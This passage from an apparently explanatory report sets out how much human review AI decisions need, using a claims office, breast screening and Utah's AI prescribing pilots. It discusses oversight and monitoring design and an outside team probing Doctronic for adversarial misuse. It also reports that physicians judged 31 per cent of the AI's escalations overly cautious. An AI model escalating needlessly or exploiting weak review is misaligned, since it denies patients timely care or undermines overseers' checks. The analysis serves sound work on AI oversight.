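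*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) approaches the same problem by starting with a target error rate. It defines rules for releasing an AI's answer or escalating it to an expert. The rules aim to automate as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers within the target. The paper also derives how much expert checking this guarantee requires. This approach suits an office that can set a limit, such as one wrong payment in 200, but struggles to put a price on errors. The office would still need a separate target for each class of decision.

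When the stakes differ, the AI's confidence alone is a poor guide to which claims a handler should review first. Suppose the AI is 99.5 per cent sure that it should refuse a £10,000 claim, a wrong refusal costs the customer the full amount, and review catches half of wrong refusals. Reviewing the claim then saves 0.005 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £25 on average. A handler should look at it before a £40 claim that the AI is unsure about.

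*Prescribing Partnership* (Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) bases delegation on both the AI's uncertainty and the criticality of the task, and applies the idea to clinical coding, which turns medical records into standard codes. Kumar and Chakraborty report an F1 score of 0.82 for their system against 0.74 for the comparison, where F1 combines missed codes with wrongly added ones. They also report 45 per cent less effort and a 37 per cent lower mental burden. Their best threshold for delegation was 0.75, and a trial-and-error learning method moved it to about 0.72. The abstract gives no sample size and doesn't separate human coders' results from simulated ones. Until that is clear, the study is weak evidence for what a coding department would gain, and it doesn't justify using the 0.75 threshold in a claims office.

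### How authority affects effort

So far m has been fixed, but reviewers may look less carefully as the AI improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the organisation wants, but the person can learn about the options by making an effort. People have more reason to make that effort if they hold the authority and can't simply rely on the AI. An organisation that needs the effort may therefore do better by giving the decision to the person, and even by investing less in the AI's reliability.

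Suppose an upgrade in the claims office cuts the AI's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but handlers check less carefully and miss 80 per cent of errors instead of 50. The cost of errors that get through falls from £5 to £4 a case, instead of to the £2.50 the office had expected.

The model is theoretical, and the size of the effect will vary. In the fact-checking experiment, people did make less effort when the AI gave them a confident estimate, but this barely affected how much they knew. Showing them the full estimate was still the best policy for statements they had to judge. This finding is useful for organisations whose rules require a person to make every decision.

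### Dividing cases by risk in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a division of work between AI and radiologists in actual screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

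Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI support (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 screened with standard reading (5.0 per 1,000). False positives were about as common in both groups. Radiologists made 44.2 per cent fewer readings with AI support (61,248 against 109,692). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had found a smaller difference (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000) that just missed statistical significance.

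Screening could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of less than 20 per cent, and the upper end of the confidence interval is an increase of 18 per cent.

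The trial shows that AI support was not much worse on interval cancers, but does not show whether it was better. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the plausible range runs from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support to 0.28 more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless says the trial achieved a 12 per cent reduction. The evidence on sensitivity is firmer. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without, and the share of women without cancer who were correctly given the all-clear was the same in both groups.

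MASAI is good evidence for having a second radiologist read the highest-risk mammograms, but not for letting the AI decide, because a radiologist read every mammogram. No group of women was screened by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than either would alone. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, also points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and didn't assess cost-effectiveness.

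When cases are divided by an AI's score, the ones it wrongly scores as safe get the lightest check. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a mammography model on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but the figure for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would have examined the mammograms of more than half the women who later developed an interval cancer. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, but an office that divides claims by score should still check some of those its AI scores as safe.

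### How much review a quality target needs

If the office has a target for accuracy instead of a price for errors, it can work out how many cases to review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, an independent researcher's mathematical model of delegated AI work, gives the minimum share as

(target accuracy − AI's accuracy) ÷ (AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch).

If an AI is right on 98 per cent of claims and reviewers catch half of the errors in the claims they review, reaching 98.5 per cent accuracy requires reviewing 0.005 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or half, of the claims. Reaching 99 per cent requires reviewing all of them. For 99.5 per cent, the formula gives 150 per cent, which is impossible, so the office would need a better AI or better reviewers. This calculation takes a minute and could prevent a manager from promising accuracy that no amount of review can achieve.

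Azevedo also warns against setting an AI's authority by the quality of its work after reviewers have corrected it. In one worked example, an AI is right 66.7 per cent of the time, and reviewers who catch 70 per cent of its errors raise that to 90 per cent. An organisation that sees only the 90 per cent will give the AI authority based partly on its reviewers' work. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends recording results both before and after correction.

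The evidence for the model comes from simulation. In one set of runs, a policy based on corrected results gave the AI 36 per cent too much authority. Azevedo also applied the formulas to a reconstructed software-delivery workflow with 2,400 items, which he calls "semi-real". Accuracy at the review stage was 62 per cent before correction and 90 per cent after it. The simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so their agreement shows that the mathematics is consistent, but a real office could still behave differently. In particular, the model assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors and that a £30 overpayment is as bad as a false fraud referral.

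### Blanket trust and blanket restriction under the rule

Blanket trust is the right policy if, for every class of decision, letting the AI decide alone is better than having a person review its decision or decide instead, counting both the harm from errors and the time people spend. This can happen when all errors do little harm and are easy to undo, or when the AI is so much better than people that their intervention usually makes its decisions worse.

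Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, health technology chief executive Neal Khosla and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel take the second view of medicine. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping people involved may make results worse. The fact-checking and radiology experiments support part of this, since people in both made poor use of the AI's predictions. But both experiments also found cases that people should decide, and the radiologists benefited from clinical history that the AI did not have.

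For the claims office, the word "every" is a problem because it covers large fire claims as well as broken phones. Suppose a wrong decision on a large fire claim costs £50,000, a careful review costs £60, and reviewers miss half of the errors. Skipping the review then saves money on average only if the AI is wrong on fewer than about one in 417 of these claims. An office that sees a few dozen of them a year cannot quickly establish whether the error rate is that low, even if the AI does well on claims for broken phones.

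A ban and compulsory approval are both blanket restrictions, but they need different justifications. A ban is right if handlers working alone cost less in every class of case, or if the office has no idea how often the AI is wrong and can't undo the results. Compulsory approval is right if every class contains errors costly enough to justify the check and reviewers catch enough of them. It is also reasonable when the office can't tell in advance which cases will be expensive.

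Prescribing drugs comes closer to these conditions than most office work. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) argues for limiting AI in prescribing to the role of a heavily supervised support tool, and for placing liability on the institutions that control its design and deployment. The case for supervision is strong where a wrong drug can do permanent harm before anyone notices. A doctor who signs off a recommendation may have had no say in how the system produces it, so the point about liability also counters a common defence of compulsory approval, that it makes a named person responsible.

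Elsewhere, uniform approval can cost more than it saves. In the claims example with 90 per cent recovery, the difference is £4,640 a day. Approving small payments also leaves handlers less time for refusals and fraud referrals. A ban may lead some staff to use AI without permission.

Several researchers have proposed dividing the work instead. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone on patient cases that meet defined criteria and support clinicians on the others. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports that cardiologist Eric Topol and AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a "division of labor" in radiology. Rajpurkar also co-authored the radiology experiment, so his proposal and its findings aren't independent support for each other.

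### Starting levels for the three claims decisions

The office can choose a starting level for each decision on its list. Assume again that the AI is wrong on 5 per cent of cases in each group, as in the mixed workload, and that reviewers miss half of its errors. A small overpayment costs £30, which the office writes off. For refusals, suppose a third of wrongly refused customers win an appeal after £50 worth of trouble and the others lose £500, so K is £350. The £3,000 for a false fraud referral is the placeholder from the earlier example.

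| Decision | K | Saving from prior review, per case | Starting authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | £30 | £0.75 | Acts and is reviewed afterwards |
| Refusal | £350 | £8.75 | Acts after approval |
| Fraud referral | £3,000 | £75 | Advises only |

On cost alone, the office would check only a sample of small payments from the first day. Reviewing all of them for the first few weeks is worth the extra money because the 5 per cent figure is a guess, and the reviews will let the office measure it.

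For fraud referrals, a saving of £75 justifies a much more expensive check than a £3 glance. The office could pay an investigator £40 to read the evidence and reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. This check saves more than it costs if the AI is wrong on more than about 2.7 per cent of referrals. If the AI's error rate turns out to be lower, the office should remember that doubling the £3,000 would halve the break-even rate.

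## Testing a system before it acts with less supervision

The starting levels for the three claims decisions are based on a guess that the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Before the office reduces review, it needs to measure the actual error rate while harming as few customers as possible. It can do this by testing the system in stages, each with less supervision than the last.

In a silent trial, the AI assesses live claims and records what it would have done, while handlers decide as usual without seeing its output. Somebody later compares the two sets of decisions. Because the AI can't influence the handlers, this gives the office its fairest measure of how often they agree. The trial also shows how well the software handles blurred photographs and half-finished forms. It can't show how handlers will behave once they see a recommendation, whether the link to the bank works, or what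 fraudsters will do when they learn which claims get through.

The next stage is prior approval of every case. The office can see how the people and the software work together, and handlers can stop errors before they reach customers. But automation bias may lead handlers to agree with the AI more often even though it is no better. The office also can't see what the prevented errors would have done. If a handler stops a wrong refusal, for example, the office never learns whether that customer would have appealed.

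In the next stage, the AI acts first and handlers review every case afterwards. For the first time, the office sees the consequences of decisions that nobody stopped, such as complaints, returned payments and appeals. Mistakes at this stage affect real customers, so it suits small payments far better than fraud referrals.

The last stage is reviewing a sample of claims, which takes little enough work to continue indefinitely. This can show whether the overall error rate is gradually rising, but a fault that affects only a few claims can go undetected for weeks.

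### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The US state of Utah is testing AI prescribing in much this way. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside particular rules for one company in return for reports on how the product performs. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The stated aim is to find out whether automated renewals can reduce the delays that leave patients without their medicines.

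The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets narrow limits on the AI. It may renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

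A patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either recommends the renewal or refers the request to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

The agreement doesn't require a silent trial. As evidence that the AI was ready, Doctronic's proposal cites a comparison with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a new complaint also differs from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood-pressure drug, so the study provides little evidence of how often the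 AI would renew the wrong prescription.

Testing on renewals themselves has three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself, and physicians review every one afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both say that in the first phase, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Published accounts of this phase disagree, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* clarifies the rule. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but under an amendment each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions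 of its own.

The amendment makes the test much stronger. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might have included 150 on blood-pressure tablets and only 5 on blood thinners, and the AI would have gained authority over blood thinners based on those five cases. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If each class counts as a group, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next stage.

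Accounts of the second phase differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10 per cent of cases in phase two, and Dinsmore also describes sampling as starting right after the first 250. Under the agreement, sampling starts in phase three, and the state's list of later changes doesn't alter that. In phase two, physicians must review every renewal, though only after the AI has sent it.

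### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases. Physicians considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

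At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would agree with 655 of those recommendations. It would escalate the other 280, and physicians would judge that 193 needed escalating and 87 didn't. The 91 per cent therefore covers only the requests the AI recommended renewing. Across all 1,000, the first physician would agree with the AI on 848, or about 85 per cent.

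A program that renewed everything without reading it would provide a baseline for judging the 85 per cent agreement between Doctronic's AI and physicians. If physicians would have approved renewal in the 87 cases where they called the AI overly cautious, they favoured renewal in 742 of the 1,000 cases, so the program would have agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. The AI did better than that, but by less than a figure of 91 per cent alone would suggest.

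The two kinds of disagreement also have very different consequences. An overly cautious escalation makes a patient wait for a physician, while a careless renewal could keep her on a drug that is hurting her. In its data sheet, the state welcomed the caution and said the Office wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The tuned system would need testing again, because these results are for the old settings.

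Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure: in 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians thought renewal was appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually disagreed with the request. This is useful evidence that physicians differ, but it is a poor measure of the AI, because reviewing only the unfavourable verdicts could only raise the figure. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician would approve 910 and the second about 60 more. If a second physician had also reviewed the 910 and questioned 5 per cent of them, about 45 approvals would have been in dispute.

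The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in reaching the later phases. Their judgements may still be right, and the state has begun an independent review. An office testing its own claims software should watch for a similar conflict of interest, because the manager who bought the system may also supervise the people who grade it.

### An outside attack and a call to stop

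The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that, after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that an outside security team had tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial users. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

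The first 250 patients could not have provided this information, because most people renewing a prescription aren't trying to trick the software. The claims office's silent trial has a similar gap. It will include whatever fraud people attempt in those weeks, but not the fraud they will attempt once they know that software is paying the claims, so the office should hire someone to try to defraud the system.

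In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on poor treatment for years.

The state declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer to the charge that the first phase was dangerous, but it doesn't settle the board's larger worry, which was whether the AI should later renew prescriptions alone. The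 state offered to share its data with the board, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The pilot's first term runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and the state must approve both an extension and the move to phase two.

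### Why agreement is not correctness

Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician didn't know about it either, so the physician and the AI could agree and both be wrong.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a pharmacy's dispensing record may leave out information such as recent kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, an allergic reaction after a single dose, or a hospital note saying that a doctor has stopped the drug. A patient taking an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since her last prescription, which could make the drug unsuitable. Adding reviewers won't help if they all read the same incomplete record.

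The memorandum responds that ordinary care often has the same gaps. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the record alone, telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests from a queue with little individual review. The comparison is fair, and it would be wrong to hold the AI to a standard that nobody meets. But the memorandum also concedes that missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

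The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why any patient declined. The Office chose not to require this, partly because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service if it did.

An AI system that disagrees with a clinician isn't necessarily wrong. In Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits, experts judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1 per cent of the cases in which it and the clinician gave different diagnoses.

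To measure correctness, the claims office needs evidence that neither the AI nor the handler used. It could pick 200 claims at random, phone the repairers, obtain the full policy files and have an experienced handler decide each claim without seeing either earlier answer. This is slow and costs far more than counting how often the AI and the handler agree, so the office can do it only for a sample. It can also wait for appeals and repayments, although some errors will never lead to either.

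A high agreement rate can be misleading even when the reviewers are always right. In the mixed workload, the AI recommends paying 1,700 of 2,000 claims. If the correct decisions have a similar split, a program that paid every claim would agree with perfect reviewers about 85 per cent of the time while missing every claim that should be refused and every fraud. The office should therefore report agreement separately for payments, refusals and referrals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly requires Doctronic's monthly reports to give separate agreement rates for renewals and denials.

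### Weighing errors by severity

Like a single accuracy figure, an agreement rate has the weakness of counting all errors equally, whether they are small overpayments or false fraud referrals. Doctronic's permitted drugs originally included both vitamin D and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and treating a wrong renewal of each as equally serious would make no medical sense. The company graded its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and the cases it had reported after three months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades are more informative than the agreement rate, though the company assigned them itself.

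Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded by proposing stricter rules in its May memorandum. It recommended removing flecainide from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned operations before every refill, and to pass the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. It also proposed a physician visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results on file. The state later removed both flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

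None of this needed a large sample. The physicians could say in advance which drugs would do the most harm if renewed by mistake, much as the claims office could pick out fraud referrals before it tested anything.

### Two later pilots

Legion Health's pilot renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physician agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent for the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescription goes out, and 99 per cent for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Its early result, whether taken as 91 or 97 per cent, would have missed Legion's first threshold.

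Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and goes further because its AI writes new prescriptions. A patient photographs her face and fills in her medical history, and the software scores her acne and chooses a treatment. The risk is lower in other ways. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says the pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that it excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, and that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

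| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Prescribes eight acne creams and gels |
| Physicians approve every case first | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
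| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

By its own account, Nolla did more testing before launch. Its chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, the company claims that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96 per cent of cases in internal tests. Neither claim includes enough detail to show whether the doctors decided independently of the AI, as they would in a proper silent trial.

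The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### What a clean record can rule out

If a system is tested on 100 patients and no serious event occurs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate of such events is still about 3 per cent. When the chance of a serious event is p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper bound, which is roughly 3 divided by n. If the true rate were higher than that, n clean cases in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

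| Cases with no serious event | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Serious events a day at that rate, among 2,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 60 |
| 250 | About 1.2% | About 24 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 6 |

The true rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. But after watching 1,000 clean cases, a claims manager still can't rule out six serious events a day once the system handles every case. In the earlier blood thinner example, five clean cases would leave an upper bound of 45 per cent.

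Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. The office handles that many claims in 15 working days, but it makes only 60 fraud referrals a day, so the same evidence about referrals would take 500 working days, or two years. The office most wants strong evidence about serious and uncommon decisions, but it has the fewest cases of these to learn from. This is one reason to limit the AI to advising on referrals for a long time. For Nolla, a bound of 3 per cent after 100 patients would be alarming for heart attacks but is tolerable for a peeling chin.

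The calculation assumes that somebody notices every serious event. If reviewers and customers notice only half of them, the upper bound after 250 cases with no serious event noticed is about 2.4 per cent. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that it doesn't know how the people who choose to use Doctronic differ from other patients. If they are healthier or better at describing their medicines, the results will overstate how well Doctronic works for other patients.

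A clean record under prior approval may also reflect the masking that Azevedo warned about, in which the AI gets credit for its reviewers' work. The office should therefore count the serious errors that handlers stopped.

Agreement rates are uncertain too. If an office tests 100 cases and handlers agree with the AI on 95, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. If a system needs at least 95 agreements in 100 to pass, one with a true rate of 93 per cent has about a 29 per cent chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 97 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of failing.

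Legion's first gate allows at most 4 disagreements in 250. A system that just passes, with 246 agreements, could have a true agreement rate from about 96 to 99.4 per cent. The second gate allows at most 9 disagreements in 1,000, which narrows the range to about 98.3 to 99.5 per cent. Setting the stricter figure for the larger sample makes sense, because a 250-case test can't reliably distinguish a 98 per cent system from a 99 per cent one.

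### What sampling misses

Once the office checks only 10 per cent of cases, each faulty case has a 90 per cent chance of going unchecked. The chance that n faulty cases all go unchecked is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 10 per cent when n is 22. A repeated fault must therefore affect 22 cases before the office has a 90 per cent chance of checking at least one. At a sampling rate of 5 per cent, the lower end of Doctronic's third phase, the fault must affect 45 cases.

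Suppose the claims AI misreads one garage's invoices and overpays three customers a day. With 10 per cent sampling, it takes eight working days, and 24 wrong payments, to reach a 90 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. If the reviewer fails to recognise half the errors she sees, 10 per cent sampling works like 5 per cent, and it takes three weeks to reach the same chance of catching the fault. Monthly sampling adds further delay because nobody looks until the month is over.

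The office can accept this for a £30 overpayment, but if the error were a wrong fraud referral, 22 people would come under suspicion before there was a good chance that anyone had checked one of their files.

The office can catch more of the costly errors with the same number of checks by sampling large payments more heavily. Suppose 100 of its 1,700 daily payments are for more than £500. A flat 10 per cent sample covers 170 payments, of which about 10 are large. The office could instead check all 100 large payments and 70 of the 1,600 small ones. It would then take longer to find a repeated fault among the small payments. The fault would have to affect 52 of them before the office had a 90 per cent chance of sampling one, but at £30 each, those cases would total £1,560.

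The office should add cases with complaints, appeals or returned payments to the random sample, since these are more likely to be wrong. It still needs the randomly chosen cases to estimate the overall error rate and to find mistakes in customers' favour that nobody will complain about.

### Fixing the gate before the results arrive

A promotion gate is of little use if somebody can choose it after seeing the results. The system with a true agreement rate of 93 per cent has a 29 per cent chance of passing a gate of 95 in 100. If its manager may test three separate batches and count the best one, that chance rises to 64 per cent. She may do this honestly, believing that the first batch was unlucky because of a storm and that the second contained too many new handlers.

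A supporter of Doctronic can cite its 97 per cent result, while a sceptic can cite 85 per cent for all requests over the same five months. The signed agreement doesn't specify which figure decides whether the system can advance, or how high that figure must be. The state now describes its clinical pilots in firmer terms, saying that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before moving to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance.

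The gate should also include a minimum period. The claims office processes 250 claims an hour, so it could meet a gate of 250 cases in its first hour, with claims from only one morning and no appeals. A month of testing would include weekends, a billing cycle and perhaps some bad weather, and would give customers time to object.

For small payments, a gate for moving from full review to sampling might look like this:

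- The AI has been making payments for at least 30 working days with no change to the software.
- Experienced handlers re-examine 1,000 payments drawn at random from that period, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict.
- Errors cost less than £2 a payment on average, after recoveries. Checking a payment afterwards costs £2, so above that figure full review might still be worth paying for.
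- None of the 1,000 payments went to the wrong person.
- The head of claims and somebody who handles complaints both approve the change in writing.

If the 5 per cent error rate and the £30 overpayment are right, the average loss is £1.50 and the system passes the cost test. Under the fourth condition, the upper bound on the rate of payments to the wrong person is 0.3 per cent, which the office may decide is still too high. It should debate this before the test begins, while nobody knows whom the answer will favour.

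Requiring written approval keeps a system from gaining authority just by reaching a set count. HealthDay reports that two other Utah pilots, August AI's for refilling long-term medicines and Expect Fitness's for pelvic-floor therapy, both need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. The person who signs may notice a problem that the conditions don't cover, such as a cluster of complaints from one town. That person should be free to refuse more authority even when a system has met every condition, but should not be able to grant it if the system has failed.

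Sometimes the gate is a mistake, as Doctronic's original total of 250 probably was. Changing it during the pilot was reasonable because the new rule required more evidence for each group of drugs. An office that wants to loosen a gate after a failure should write down the new version and the reasons for it, and apply it only to cases nobody has looked at yet.

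## Making human review catch errors

The gates and starting levels for the claims office depend on handlers noticing when the AI is wrong. In the review-cost rule, m is the share of errors they miss, and most of the examples use a value of one half. In a real office, m depends partly on how many claims each handler has to review, what she sees on her screen and what happens to her when she disagrees with the AI.

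### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. Checking all 2,000 claims would then take almost 167 hours a day, which would require 21 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. An office with four reviewers would have about 58 seconds for each claim. In that time a handler can read the summary and click "approve", but she can't open the policy, compare the invoice with the photographs and phone the garage. Her manager could still truthfully report that a person approved every claim, even though none had been properly checked.

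Reviewers' workloads can grow without anybody choosing it, because the volume of work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

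The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Meanwhile, the share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Volume seems to explain this better than any special trust in AI. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and found that the AI-written ones were as likely to get human review as the others.

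Thinner review did not visibly lower quality. The company reversed about the same share of changes as before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet. Their evidence also comes from one company with generous AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools. A claims office cannot test a refusal letter the way developers can test code by running it.

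*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI code from 224 organisations, humans reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor. For people running fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

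The claims office can use its 21 reviewers better than by giving every claim five minutes. Once small payments have passed the gate for sampling, the day might look like this:

| Decision | Claims checked | Minutes each | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments (10 per cent sample) | 170 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Refusals (all) | 240 | 30 | 120 |
| Fraud referrals (all) | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 470 | | 167.8 |

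The same 21 people can now spend half an hour on each refusal and 45 minutes on each fraud referral. Until the payments pass their gate, checking all 1,700 of them for one minute each would take about three more reviewers.

At this pace, the office's four reviewers could check only 42 of the 60 fraud referrals and would have no time to check anything else. The office would have to hire people, give the AI fewer claims or let customers wait. Cutting each check to 58 seconds seems to avoid that choice, but the errors still reach customers.

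### Why trained people accept wrong answers

Time alone doesn't protect reviewers from automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure this bias among physicians using ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

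According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent consulted the AI, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse.

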